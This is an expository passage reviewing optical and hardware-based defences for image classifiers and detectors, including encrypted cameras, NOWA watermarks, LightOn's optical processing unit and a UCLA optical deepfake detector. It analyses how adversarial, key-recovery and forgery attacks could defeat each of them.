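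Bezzam and Vetterli use "adversarial attacks" to mean attempts at decryption. They tested no adversarial examples, and the certificate might well miss one. A PSNR of 18.5 dB corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 per pixel, almost four times the usual limit of 8/255 for a perturbation on CIFAR-10. Adding such a perturbation to the photograph would raise its mean squared difference from the decoded certificate by about 7%, which is probably less than the normal variation between pictures. The perceptual score behind the 99.5% figure may be more sensitive to the perturbation.

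### A watermark in what the camera cannot record

*NOWA* (Vargas, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) uses optics to mark an image so that a checker can find any edited parts. The mark depends on what the camera does not record.

If a camera records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, the scenes (0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6) both give 0.8, and the difference between the pixels is lost. The camera's null space is the set of changes to a scene that leave every reading the same. A reconstruction network has to estimate the lost difference and may return (0.31, 0.49). Its estimates follow a pattern specific to this camera and network, while editing software would fill in the difference in another way. The checker removes everything the camera could have measured, and a second network searches for pixels where the remainder doesn't fit the pattern.

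In the real system, the camera's null space depends on a phase mask, a thin transparent plate in the lens aperture that blurs the image in a designed way. On 1,000 photographs with regions altered by the image generator Stable Diffusion, the checker reached an F1 score of 0.993. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that were edited with the share of edited pixels that the checker flags, and a perfect score is 1.

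Vargas and colleagues then tried to forge the watermark in three ways, making 1,000 forgeries with each. A higher F1 again means the checker did better.

| Attack | What the attacker had | What the attacker did | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the camera | 7,000 raw camera outputs, 10,000 public photographs and the reconstruction network | Trained a generative model to turn public photographs into fake raw outputs, then reconstructed them | 0.901 |
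| Imitating the finished images | 7,000 watermarked images and 10,000 public photographs | Trained a generative model to turn public photographs directly into fake watermarked images | 0.913 |
| Estimating the blur | 7,000 raw camera outputs, 10,000 public photographs and the reconstruction network | Estimated the PSF from the raw outputs, blurred public photographs with it, then reconstructed them | 0.946 |

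These attackers had many examples but lacked the optical parameters and matching pairs of raw and finished images. Vargas and colleagues leave attacks that use such pairs to future work. The attackers also did not adjust their forgeries to fool the checker, as an adaptive attacker would.

Vargas and colleagues did not test adversarial examples against a classifier either. They trained the checker to tolerate random noise, and its F1 stayed above 0.98 when they added noise to the edited images. This tolerance is useful for ordinary photographs, but an adversarial perturbation, like noise, is a slight change spread over the whole image. It is unknown whether the checker would flag one.

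### How many known scenes reveal a fixed key

All these cameras encode the scene linearly, as a single-pixel camera does, so the same algebra applies. Suppose the key is fixed and the attacker can read the raw measurements y = Φs for some scenes s that they know.

Suppose a pattern has two unknown entries, φ₁ and φ₂. A scene with brightnesses (2, 1) gives a reading of 2, and a scene with (1, 3) gives 1, so 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 2 and φ₁ + 3φ₂ = 1. The only solution is φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0, which means the first mirror is on and the second is off.

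For n pixels, the attacker needs n linearly independent scenes, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Put the scenes side by side as the columns of a matrix S, and their readings as the columns of Y. Then

Y = ΦS, so Φ = YS⁻¹

For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, 784 scenes are enough to recover Φ. Taking fewer measurements doesn't help the defender, because every scene gives one equation for each pattern. With 196 patterns, Φ has 196 × 784 = 153,664 unknown entries, and 784 scenes give exactly that many equations.

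*Bi-level Protected Compressive Sampling* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2014) gives the same count for compressive ciphers in general. It also describes a shortcut for patterns of zeros and ones. If an attacker sets the pixel brightnesses to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of the reading show which mirrors are on, so in theory one scene is enough. A real detector can't cover that range for 784 pixels, but a noiseless 16-bit detector could handle 16 pixels at a time and would need 49 scenes.

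An attacker who cannot choose the scenes needs more scenes. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Known-plaintext attack and ciphertext-only attack for encrypted single-pixel imaging*, simulated a camera with 1,024 pixels and used photographs of faces as the known scenes. With 1,024 photographs, they recovered about 97% of the pattern pixels, but pictures decoded with that key were poor. With 4,096, they recovered over 99.8% and could decode new pictures. Faces resemble one another, which probably makes many of the equations nearly redundant. When the patterns were public and only their order was secret, 92 photographs were enough.

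*On Known-Plaintext Attacks to a Compressed Sensing-Based Encryption* (2013) shows that a single known scene and its readings fit so many candidate matrices that searching for the right one is infeasible. A fixed key can therefore survive a small leak, but not if scenes and their readings keep leaking.

Some cameras have much weaker keys than this count suggests. If every point of the scene casts the same pattern, a photograph of a single point of light shows the whole PSF. Vargas and colleagues measured their own camera this way, using a pinhole lit from behind, and anyone who could borrow the camera and read its raw output could do the same. *OpEnCam* (2023) describes a lensless camera whose two masks make the pattern depend on the point's position. The camera withstood three specific kinds of known-scene attack in tests, but its encoding is still linear, so enough independent known scenes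 would in principle determine it.

Byrne and colleagues accept that known scenes reveal a keynet's key. They reply that an attacker would need physical access to the camera, which its owner keeps in a locked room. That is reasonable for a camera in a private home. But the scrambled images are public, so the attacker only has to know what was in front of the camera. If the camera faces a street, anyone can hold a known picture in front of it.

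### Fresh patterns for every frame

If the camera draws a new Φ for each frame, the attacker can't combine equations from different frames. Each known scene gives one equation for a pattern with 784 unknown entries, and the next scene gives one for a different pattern. Even 784 known scenes don't help the attacker find the patterns for frame 785.

Fresh patterns also stop an intruder from replaying old readings. *Low-complexity Multiclass Encryption by Compressed Sensing* (2013) points out that a reused matrix gives similar readings for similar scenes, so an intruder can recognise a scene that resembles a known one. Fresh matrices prevent this too, though *Restricted Structural Random Matrix for Compressive Sensing* (2020) notes that the readings still reveal the signal's total energy.

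The drawback is managing the key. A truly random Φ of 196 on/off patterns takes 153,664 secret bits per frame, while the simplest perfect cipher would need only 784 bits to hide 784 black-or-white pixels. In practice, the camera and the computer would both generate the patterns from a short shared seed. The system is then only as secure as the generator and the place where the computer keeps the seed.

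A single-pixel camera can change its patterns easily, because it already shows a new one for every reading. Bezzam and Vetterli's display can also change its pattern between pictures. A printed fibre bundle or a phase mask glued into a lens is fixed, so the keynet and NOWA designs have to rely on nobody collecting enough data to work out the key.

### An attacker who cannot read the raw measurements

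Without y, the attacker can write down ΦS but cannot form the equation y = ΦS. Whether this protects the classifier depends on what else the attacker can see.

An attacker who sees the recovered pictures may not need to know Φ. With a complete set of measurements and little noise, the recovered picture equals the scene for any usable Φ. With fewer measurements, the attacker needs the matrix B from the previous section, which turns the scene into the recovered picture. As long as the program keeps the same coefficients, they can use the same algebra as before to find B from n known scenes and their recovered pictures, without knowing Φ.

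If the attacker sees only the labels, they have to use queries or transfer attacks. There is some evidence on this from software defences that scramble images with a secret key and train the classifier on the results. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested such a defence in three ways:

- The attacker perturbed a scrambled image and unscrambled it with a guessed key.
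- The attacker averaged the gradient over 30 keys.
- The attacker trained a substitute classifier with a key of their own.

The paper reports that the defence remained robust. But *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), which proposes a newer defence of the same kind, says that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier one. Withstanding attacks with guessed or averaged keys is therefore not enough to show that a secret key works.

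### Changed data and changed objects

As with the single-pixel camera, a secret key is most useful against someone who alters stored measurements. If the camera also changes its key, a forged or replayed measurement will probably not fit the expected one. (Ordinary encryption with an authentication code does the same for a stored file, and its security is much better understood. Optical encoding has the advantage of acting before any file exists, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a separate encryption step can be too costly for small sensors.)

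Against someone who changes the object, the key does little. Write R for the recovery program and f for the classifier, as before. If the system reconstructs faithful pictures, then R(Φ(s + δ)) ≈ s + δ, and so

f(R(Φ(s + δ))) ≈ f(s + δ)

Because the key cancels out, the attacker can optimise δ for the classifier, or for a substitute, as if the camera were an ordinary one. Using fresh patterns doesn't change this, because the recovery program undoes each one. A blurred reconstruction, such as the lensless camera's, may still remove faint perturbations, but that protection comes from the blur, not the key. A keynet never reconstructs the picture, but its keys also cancel exactly, so the attacker can ignore them too.

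Watermarks and certificates have a similar gap. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign and a NOWA camera photographs the sign, the image gets a valid watermark because nobody has edited it since. The same applies to photographs of other pictures. Bezzam and Vetterli tested their cameras on images displayed on a monitor, as did Vargas and colleagues. A forger could edit a photograph, display it on a monitor and photograph the monitor with the genuine camera. The watermark would correctly show which camera took the picture, but the scene would be false.

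A key helps against a changed object only if the attacker can't predict the classifier's input from the scene. Making the input unpredictable usually lowers accuracy. In a side experiment without keyed layers, Byrne and colleagues shuffled the pixels of face photographs and retrained a recognition network on them. Heavy shuffling lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 83%. They were measuring privacy and did not check whether the shuffling made the network harder to fool.

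## A random optical layer inside the network

In 2021, the French company LightOn developed a defence that uses a scattering material as one layer of a neural network. An ordinary camera takes the picture, and the network's convolutional layers, which pick out edges, textures and shapes, process it digitally. A beam of light then carries the result through the scattering material, and a last digital layer turns the output into a label. The scattering layer is meant for parameter obfuscation, as no file contains its parameters. The optics can't filter a perturbation out of the scene because they never receive light from it.

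A sticker on the object and an edit to the stored picture both pass through the same digital layers before reaching the optical layer, so the difference between scene-side and data-side attacks matters less here than in the earlier designs. The defence depends on whether an attacker can learn the hidden parameters or succeed without them.

### The optical processing unit

LightOn calls its device an optical processing unit (OPU). It works in three steps.

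1. A computer reduces the data to zeros and ones and sets the mirrors of a digital micromirror device to match.
2. A beam of coherent light, such as a laser's, reflects off the mirrors and passes through a scattering medium, for example a layer of white polymer, which mixes the light from all the mirrors.
3. A camera records the brightness of the mixed light at many points, on a scale of 256 levels.

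In symbols, the unit computes

y = |Ux|²

where x is the list of zeros and ones, y is the list of brightness readings, and U describes the scattering medium. Each entry of U is a complex number for one mirror and one camera pixel. Its length gives the strength of the light that gets from that mirror to that pixel, and its angle gives the phase, which is how far the wave is out of step.

Suppose there are two mirrors and one camera pixel, and the row of U for that pixel is (3, −2). With only the first mirror on, the reading is 3² = 9. With only the second on, it is (−2)² = 4. With both on, it is (3 − 2)² = 1, because the two waves nearly cancel out. (In a real unit, most pairs of waves are only partly out of step.)

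The entries of U behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, but nobody chose them or knows their values. U can have up to a million rows and a million columns, and storing it at that size would take about 8 terabytes.

In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues put an OPU into VGG-16, a standard image classifier. VGG-16 ends with three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and the OPU replaced the middle one. They tested the resulting network, VGG-OPU, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

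### Training around an unknown layer

A network normally learns by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards, multiplying by each layer's weights to find how much the earlier weights contributed to the error. Doing this at the optical layer would require knowing U. The rounding to zeros and ones is another obstacle, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

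Cappelli and colleagues overcame both obstacles with direct feedback alignment (DFA), a 2016 training method that replaces the missing step with fixed random numbers. They combined it with backpropagation.

1. Run a training image through the whole network, including the real OPU, to get a probability for each class.
2. Subtract the correct answer to get the error e. On CIFAR-10 this is a list of ten numbers.
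3. Train the layer after the OPU by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Multiply e by B, a table of random numbers that stays the same throughout training. This gives one number for each input of the OPU.
5. Treat these numbers as if they had come back through the OPU. Use them to train the fully connected layer before it, then continue down through the convolutional layers by ordinary backpropagation.

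For the layer just before the OPU, the change in the weights is proportional to

δW = −[(B·e) ⊙ f′(a)] · hᵀ

Here h is the layer's input, a is its output before the activation function f, and f′ is the slope of f. Backpropagation uses the same formula, with the weights of the layers above in place of B.

The network can learn even though the numbers in B are random. Suppose it gives a picture of a cat a 70% probability of "dog" and 30% of "cat". The error e is then +0.7 for "dog", −0.7 for "cat" and zero for the other eight classes. B turns e into an arbitrary push on the layer below, but the push is in the same direction for every cat that the network mistakes for a dog. During training, the weights gradually adjust so that these pushes reduce the error.

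### The first tests

For the white-box tests, Cappelli and colleagues used a real OPU with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs and ran 50 steps of PGD. They tried two ways of getting a gradient past the unit. One was the training shortcut, which multiplies the error by B. The other was a form of BPDA that replaced the rounding with a smooth curve and U with an unrelated random matrix.

Depending on ε, VGG-OPU was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than an ordinary VGG-16. At the largest ε the ordinary network's accuracy was zero, so VGG-OPU's was 40% at most. Attacks using BPDA did no better than attacks using the training shortcut. Cappelli and colleagues took this to mean that hidden parameters, unlike hidden gradients, defeat BPDA.

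Hiding U shouldn't matter to a black-box attacker. Cappelli and colleagues tested this with a simulated OPU, limiting attacks to changes of 8/256 per pixel and 15,000 queries. Two of the three attacks, NES and bandits, estimate the gradient from the network's responses to random changes. The OPU lowered their success rates by 5 and 10 points on CIFAR-10, and by about 1 point on CIFAR-100. The parsimonious attack, much the strongest of the three, instead searches for the best combination of changes to blocks of pixels. Its success rate fell from 100% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and to 76% on CIFAR-100.

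The defence is a real improvement on having none, but the network still misclassified 70% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that it had classified correctly before the attack. In 2017, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy, measured on all the test images, against a white-box attack of about the same size.

In the transfer tests, the attacker ran PGD on an ordinary VGG-16 and used the resulting images against VGG-OPU. VGG-OPU's accuracy was 15 to 45 points higher than an ordinary target network's on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points higher on CIFAR-100. A version of VGG-OPU with about 80% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images withstood the attacks better than one with 85%, so part of the robustness came with a loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

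Cappelli and colleagues then removed parts of the defence to see which ones mattered. Training with DFA gave no protection by itself against attacks that estimate the gradient. The table shows the effect of adding the other parts to a network trained with DFA. The middle columns give the fall in the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10.

| Added part | Bandits attack | Parsimonious attack | Robustness to transfer attacks |
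|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 0 or 1 | about 5 points | 20 points | unchanged |
| Random projection, \|Ux\|² | about 5 points | almost none | lower |
| Both, as in the OPU | 20 points | 40 points | slightly lower |

None of this protection requires optics, because a computer can also round numbers and multiply them by a random matrix, as the simulated OPU did in the black-box tests. Cappelli and colleagues say that rounding works by making the network's loss harder to navigate, even for a black-box attack, an explanation that is close to a definition of gradient masking.

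The protection against transfer attacks came entirely from the training method, and adding the OPU reduced it. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that a network trained with DFA uses different features from one trained by backpropagation, so perturbations made for one work poorly on the other. If they are right, an attacker would do better to train the substitute with DFA too. The published code makes this easy, but their tests used a substitute trained by backpropagation.

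### How strong were the gradient attacks?

Only the white-box figures depend on hiding U, and the better the attacker's replacement for U, the more reliable they are. A random matrix unrelated to U is a very poor replacement, because the gradient it gives for the OPU's 512 inputs points in a direction unrelated to the true gradient. Two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine between them is typically about 1/√512 = 0.044 in size. A small step in the wrong direction therefore changes the loss by about 4% as much as an equal step along the true gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

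Expectation over transformation doesn't help the attacker, because this defence has one fixed U. If the attacker averages gradients over many unrelated matrices, they point in wrong directions and mostly cancel out.

In practice the attacks did more damage than one would expect from the 4%, possibly because some changes to the image disturb the features a lot, and almost any large disturbance is enough to change the label. The training shortcut also guides an attack somewhat better than a fresh random matrix would, because the network's weights adapted to B during training. But both attacks are much weaker than one that uses a good estimate of U.

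Previous defences failed because attackers using BPDA had a good stand-in for the defence, such as leaving the image unchanged. BPDA's failure with a bad stand-in shows that the attacker needs a better one, which they could get by measuring the OPU.

### Adding the layer to networks that are already robust

LightOn's second paper appeared in July 2021. Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, concede that parameter obfuscation by itself falls short of adversarial training. They therefore combined the two. They took nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection, kept the convolutional layers as they were, and replaced the final classifier with a module that computes

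softmax(W₃ · |U · sign(W₁x)|²)

Here x is the output of the convolutional layers, W₁ and W₃ are ordinary digital layers, the sign function does the rounding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The OPU again had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Only the new module needs training. Training uses unaltered images, with DFA below the OPU, and usually takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

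The networks were tested with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench figures. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, so it needs no gradient. Each attack is run only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

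The new module made all nine networks more robust and noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered images for only one. The modified networks also did better than the originals against perturbations computed for the original network and then transferred. On this basis, Cappelli and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art performance and suggested that RobustBench accept defences with hidden parameters.

However, the comparison is biased towards the module, because AutoAttack had the exact gradient of each original network but had to use a random matrix in place of U for the new module, as in the January tests. The two papers also differ on which attack is the more serious test. The January paper found BPDA with a random matrix no better than the DFA shortcut. *ROPUST* rejected the shortcut as ineffective at producing adversarial examples and relied on BPDA with a random matrix instead.

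RobustBench's rule against zero gradients applies to this network because the sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard attack must be adapted to test the network, and the result depends on how well it is adapted.

An ablation on one of the nine networks, with a simulated OPU, supports this reading. Removing the rounding or the squaring did not change the white-box results. Removing parameter obfuscation, which gave the attacker U, caused a large drop in accuracy, so much of the white-box protection came from hiding U. Replacing DFA with backpropagation also caused a large drop, which Cappelli and colleagues attribute to the loss of the partly robust features that DFA produces.

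The module made the networks more robust to the Square attack, but none of the module's parts was responsible. Retraining the original digital classifier from scratch on unaltered images, with no OPU and no DFA, had the same effect, which the researchers could not explain. Some of the improvement under AutoAttack may therefore have nothing to do with the defence. A fairer baseline would be the original network with a retrained classifier, since retraining takes about as little effort as adding the module.

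### Measuring the hidden matrix

For the cameras in the previous section, an attacker with enough known scenes could recover a fixed key by solving linear equations. An OPU is harder to work out because its camera records brightness but not phase. In the example with two mirrors, readings of 9 and 4 show that the entries have lengths 3 and 2, but not whether the waves reinforce or cancel. The reading of 1 with both mirrors on equals (3 − 2)², which is possible only if the waves are exactly opposed.

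Working out the missing phases is called phase retrieval. *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019) describes a quick way to do this for a whole matrix. The method treats the light arriving at a camera pixel as a point on a plane, whose distance from the origin is the square root of the brightness.

1. Show the unit 15 to 20 known patterns, called anchors, and the differences between them. The readings give the distances between the anchors on the map, and these fix their positions, much as a table of road distances fixes the positions of towns.
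2. Show a larger set of calibration patterns, and the difference between each of them and every anchor. The distances locate each calibration pattern on the map.
3. A position on the map includes the phase, so the equations are now linear. Solve them for U.

The map may come out rotated or mirrored, but this doesn't matter, because the brightness readings are the same either way.

Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues tested the method on one of LightOn's units, which they used through a public cloud service. They checked each matrix by using it to reconstruct a picture from light that had passed through the scattering medium. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, explained below.

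| Inputs × outputs | Time to find U | Error in the reconstructed picture |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 × 196,608 | 72 minutes | 32.0% |
| 4,096 × 65,536 | 6 minutes | 21.5% |
| 1,024 × 32,768 | 58 seconds | 10.2% |
| 512 × 8,000 (both LightOn papers) | 4 to 12 seconds | not measured |

In January 2021, Cappelli and colleagues cited the 72-minute retrieval time to argue that retrieval is impractical. That time was for about 10⁴ inputs by 10⁵ outputs with an error of 32%, and they said that reducing the error to 8% would take 19 hours. Their estimate uses the rule that halving the error takes four times as long, so reducing it to a quarter takes 16 times as long.

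But the 32% is the error in a reconstructed picture, which also depends on the camera's noise and the number of readings used in the reconstruction. The error in the matrix U could be larger or smaller.

The size matters more. The OPU in the white-box tests had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, far fewer than in the example. The cost of the method grows in proportion to M·N·log N, for N inputs and M outputs:

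(10⁵ × 10⁴ × log 10⁴) / (8,000 × 512 × log 512) ≈ 360

Dividing by 360 turns 72 minutes into about 12 seconds, and 19 hours into about 3 minutes. Using the times and sizes that Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues measured gives 4 to 6 seconds instead of 12. This extrapolation is rough because small problems have fixed overhead that the formula leaves out, and the published times seem to cover the computation but not the time needed to show the patterns. With the settings Gupta and colleagues used for small pictures, a unit with 512 inputs needs about 31,000 exposures, which would take half a minute at a hypothetical 1,000 exposures per second.

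In an appendix, Cappelli and colleagues give other reasons retrieval is difficult. Recovering a matrix with 10³ rows or columns requires processing a calibration signal with 10⁵ rows or columns, which takes a lot of memory. The OPU accepts at most 10⁶, which also limits the precision for large matrices. These limits would protect a layer with a million inputs but not one with 512, for which 31,000 exposures of 8,000 one-byte readings come to 250 megabytes.

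Their best reply is that the defender can replace U. Changing the wavelength of the light gives a new random matrix, and then only the classifier needs retraining. Regular changes would defeat an attacker whose access to the OPU ended before the latest change. They look less useful against an attacker with continuing access, because retraining the module in *ROPUST* takes about ten minutes and measuring the new matrix may take less.

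Retrieval methods have since improved. In *Single-step transmission matrix retrieval for fast imaging through multi-mode fibers*, Ancora, Dominici and colleagues (2021) reduced the usual iterative calculation to a single step. They report that this cuts computing time about tenfold and works with fewer measurements.

### Attacking with a measured matrix

Phase retrieval can be turned into an attack by using the retrieved matrix in place of the random one, and *ROPUST* includes a test of this. Cappelli and colleagues first simulated an attacker with partial knowledge:

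U′ = α · (U ⊙ M) + (1 − α) · R

R is an unrelated random matrix, α sets how much of the true matrix the attacker has, and the mask M selects the columns the attacker knows anything about. The attacker then runs one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, using U′ to compute the gradient.

Accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the attacker had even crude knowledge of U. PGD doesn't need an exact gradient, as the cat photograph showed, so a partial correlation between U′ and U may be enough. If the attacker knows something about every column, this correlation is α/√(α² + (1 − α)²). At α = 0.1 it is 0.11, already more than twice the 0.044 of an unrelated direction, and it rises to 0.39 at α = 0.3 and 0.71 at α = 0.5.

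Cappelli and colleagues then used numerical experiments to estimate how well the method of Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues would recover U. It recovered too little of U to get past the sharp drop. The attack reduced the accuracy of the defended network, but not below that of the original robust network. The researchers explain that retrieval methods search for a matrix that reproduces the OPU's outputs, but that matrix need not closely match U.

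This explanation is not very reassuring for a defender. In the example with two mirrors, the rows (3, −2) and (−3, 2) give the same reading for every pattern, so an attacker with the second row has a perfect copy of the OPU, including its gradient, even though every entry has the wrong sign. An attacker needs a matrix that predicts how the outputs change when the inputs change, and any matrix that predicts the outputs accurately for all inputs does this.

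The retrieved matrix may have been inaccurate, in which case a longer calibration would improve it. Or the attack may have used the retrieved matrix for only part of the gradient, so that otherwise harmless phase differences caused errors. A test on a physical OPU, with a substitute checked against its outputs, would settle the question.

### Attacks that need no matrix

An attacker who can send patterns to the OPU may not need to recover U at all. The OPU is only one step in a network whose other layers are known, and its inputs are only 512 zeros and ones. The attacker can measure the effect of each input directly:

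1. Run the image through the digital layers to get its 512 zeros and ones, and send them to the real OPU.
2. Switch one input from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, send the pattern again, and use the final digital layer to calculate how much the loss changed.
3. Do the same for each of the other 511 inputs.
4. Use these measured changes in place of the gradient through the OPU, and continue down through the convolutional layers by ordinary backpropagation.

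In the example with two mirrors, switching on the second mirror while the first is on changes the reading from 9 to 1. The attacker learns that switching on the second mirror lowers the reading by 8, but not that its entry is −2.

Each PGD step needs 513 exposures, so a 50-step attack needs 25,650. At 1,000 exposures per second, that takes about 26 seconds per image. Neither LightOn paper reports such an attack, although it fits their description of an attacker who has compromised the host computer. The attack would be much slower against an OPU with a million inputs, where the attacker would have to switch inputs in groups and accept a noisier estimate.

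The attacker can also do all the measuring in advance. Only one digital layer follows the OPU, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the brightness readings. Each reading is the square of a sum over the inputs, so the score is a sum over pairs of inputs:

score = Σ_i Σ_k Q_ik · x_i · x_k

Q has 512 × 513/2 = 131,328 different entries for each class. The attacker can find them by switching on each mirror alone and then each pair of mirrors together. In the example, the pair gives 1, the single mirrors give 9 and 4, and 1 − 9 − 4 = −12 is twice the product of 3 and −2. The attacker doesn't need phase retrieval and can use the same exposures for every class. With so few mirrors on, the light would be faint and the readings noisy, so a real attacker would probably use patterns with more mirrors on and solve a larger set of equations.

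Another attack targets only the digital layers before the OPU. To make the network classify a picture of a cat as a dog, an attacker can run a real picture of a dog through those layers and record the 512 zeros and ones they produce. The attacker then perturbs the cat picture until the layers produce nearly the same list. The OPU then receives nearly the same input as it would for the dog, so the network classifies the cat as a dog whatever U is. Changing the wavelength doesn't prevent this by itself, because the lists match before the light enters the scattering medium.

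How well this works depends on the digital layers in front of the optical one. VGG-OPU's convolutional layers had no adversarial training, so a small perturbation can probably change their output a lot. The digital layers in *ROPUST* come from robust networks, which limit how far a perturbation can move the features. An informed attacker might therefore only cancel out the optical module's gain in *ROPUST*, returning accuracy to about that of the original network.

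### Attacks with the hardware in the loop

No outside group seems to have published an attack on either LightOn defence. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes the OPU defence as related work but does not retest it. In 2024, *The Unlikely Hero* still described the adversarial robustness of photonic analogue hardware as unexplored. It covers attackers who flip bits in a processor's stored weights, not altered images.

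The closest evidence comes from electronic processors that also compute with physical quantities. A memory crossbar is a grid of cells that each store a weight as an electrical conductance. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs, and the currents add up along the columns, so the grid multiplies the inputs by a matrix in one step. The stored weights are never quite the intended ones and the readings are noisy, so a digital copy of the network only approximates the chip.

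In a hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker runs the real device while computing the perturbation and uses its outputs to correct the gradient. According to *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks*, an earlier study of crossbars found substantial robustness against attackers who did not account for the hardware. Attackers with full access to the crossbar removed a significant part of that gain.

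Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, carried out such an attack on a physical IBM chip made of phase-change memory, whose cells store weights in a material that changes between two structures. The chip ran a CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.3% accuracy, about 4 points less than the same network in software. Their attacker recorded the inputs x and outputs y of each layer and looked for the weights G that best explained them:

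minimise Σ ‖G·x − y‖ over G

The attacker then built a digital copy of the network with these weights, ran PGD on it using smooth approximations of the non-differentiable steps, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the chip.

These perturbations fooled the chip more often than perturbations made with a general simulation of it, so measuring the particular device gave the attacker an advantage beyond knowing its design. The attack still succeeded less often than a comparable attack on deterministic digital hardware, so the chip kept some of its robustness even when the attacker had physical access to it.

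That remaining robustness may not carry over to an OPU. Lammie and colleagues say random noise makes the chip robust, and in their simulations noise at the outputs protected the network more than noise in the weights did. An attacker can't measure random fluctuations in advance, but the main secret in an OPU is U, which stays the same between exposures until someone changes the light. Although the camera adds noise and rounding, the attacker can reduce their effect by repeating the measurement.

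Lammie and colleagues also point out two difficulties for attackers that do apply to an OPU. Getting the measurements takes good access to the hardware and a lot of knowledge about it, and perturbations fitted to one device are specific to that device. If a company has a hundred OPUs, each has a different matrix that an attacker would have to measure. These difficulties protect against perturbations fitted to U, but not against the cat picture that produces a dog's list of zeros and ones, which would work on every OPU placed after the same digital layers.

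## A diffractive optical detector for deepfake video

LightOn's optical layer was random, and nobody knew its parameters. A detector from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also places optics behind digital layers, but its designers can choose what the optics compute. It looks for deepfakes, which are videos generated or altered with AI, for example by replacing one person's face with another's. *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (Ghapandar Kashani, Chen and Ozcan, 2026) proposes the detector as a first filter for platforms that check very large numbers of videos, and claims that it resists adversarial attacks better than a fully digital detector.

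The most obvious attacker is a forger who wants the detector to label a fake video "real". The video arrives as a file, so this is a data-side attack, and the optics, like LightOn's, receive no light from the scene. Lab Manager's *UCLA-Developed Artificial Intelligence Device Identifies Objects at the Speed of Light* describes an earlier UCLA device that did identify objects from the light they reflected.

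### From video file to label

The detector works in six steps.

1. A computer picks 12 frames at random from the video, and a small network finds and crops the face in each.
2. Two more small networks examine each face, one using the pixels and the other using the frequencies.
3. A final digital layer turns the results into a phase pattern, a table of numbers between 0 and 2π. The computer puts the patterns for the 12 frames side by side.
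4. It does the same for 14 other videos and shows all the patterns together on a liquid-crystal SLM of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. Each pixel delays the light by the amount in the table.
5. A green laser beam reflects off the SLM and travels through the optical part of the system, where light from different pixels overlaps and interferes.
6. Each video has a "fake" detector and a "real" detector. Whichever receives more light gives the label.

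The optical part can contain diffractive layers, which are thin transparent plates that delay light by a different fixed amount at each point. The designers find the best delays by training a simulation, and a manufacturer can then make the plates, which need no power. K is the number of plates. When K = 0, the light crosses only empty space and ordinary lenses.

### What the light computes

Write u for the light wave leaving the SLM, with one complex number e^(iφ) for each pixel of phase φ. Travelling through space multiplies the wave by a fixed matrix P, and a diffractive layer multiplies it by a matrix D that contains the plate's delays. With two plates, the wave at the detectors is

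v = P₃D₂P₂D₁P₁u = Hu

The system is linear up to the detectors, so a single matrix H describes that part. The detectors record the wave's brightness, |v|², and this squaring lets the system do more than a linear classifier can.

Suppose there are only two pixels. The "fake" detector receives the sum of their waves, and the "real" detector receives the difference. If the phases differ by φ, the readings are 2 + 2cos φ and 2 − 2cos φ, and the score is their difference, 4cos φ. The score is +4 ("fake") when the waves are in step and −4 ("real") when they are half a cycle apart.

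If each phase can only be 0 or π, the label is "fake" when the phases match and "real" when they differ. No weighted sum of the two phases can separate these cases, because neither phase alone indicates the label. The optics can separate them because the brightness depends on the pixels' relative phase.

Extra plates give the designers more control over H, but they don't make the optics a deep network in the usual sense. A digital network has a nonlinear step after most layers, whereas the optics have only one, the squaring at the end. With no plates (K = 0), the designers can adjust only the distance the light travels and the positions of the detectors. The digital layers then have to learn patterns that produce the right answer after the light crosses empty space.

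### Accuracy

The physical detector had no diffractive layers. Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues tested K = 1 and K = 2 only in simulation. In the next table, sensitivity is the share of fake videos that the detector labels fake, and specificity is the share of real videos that it labels real.

| Test videos | K | Videos at once | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF (face swaps), experiment | 0 | 15 | 97.79% | 99.86% | 95.72% |
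| Celeb-DF, experiment | 0 | 18 | 96.13% | about 100% | – |
| Videos from Google's Veo 3, experiment | 0 | 15 | 94.80% | 97.61% | 92.00% |
| DeepSpeak (harder face swaps), simulation | 0 | – | about 77% | – | – |
| DeepSpeak, simulation | 2 | – | about 88% | – | – |

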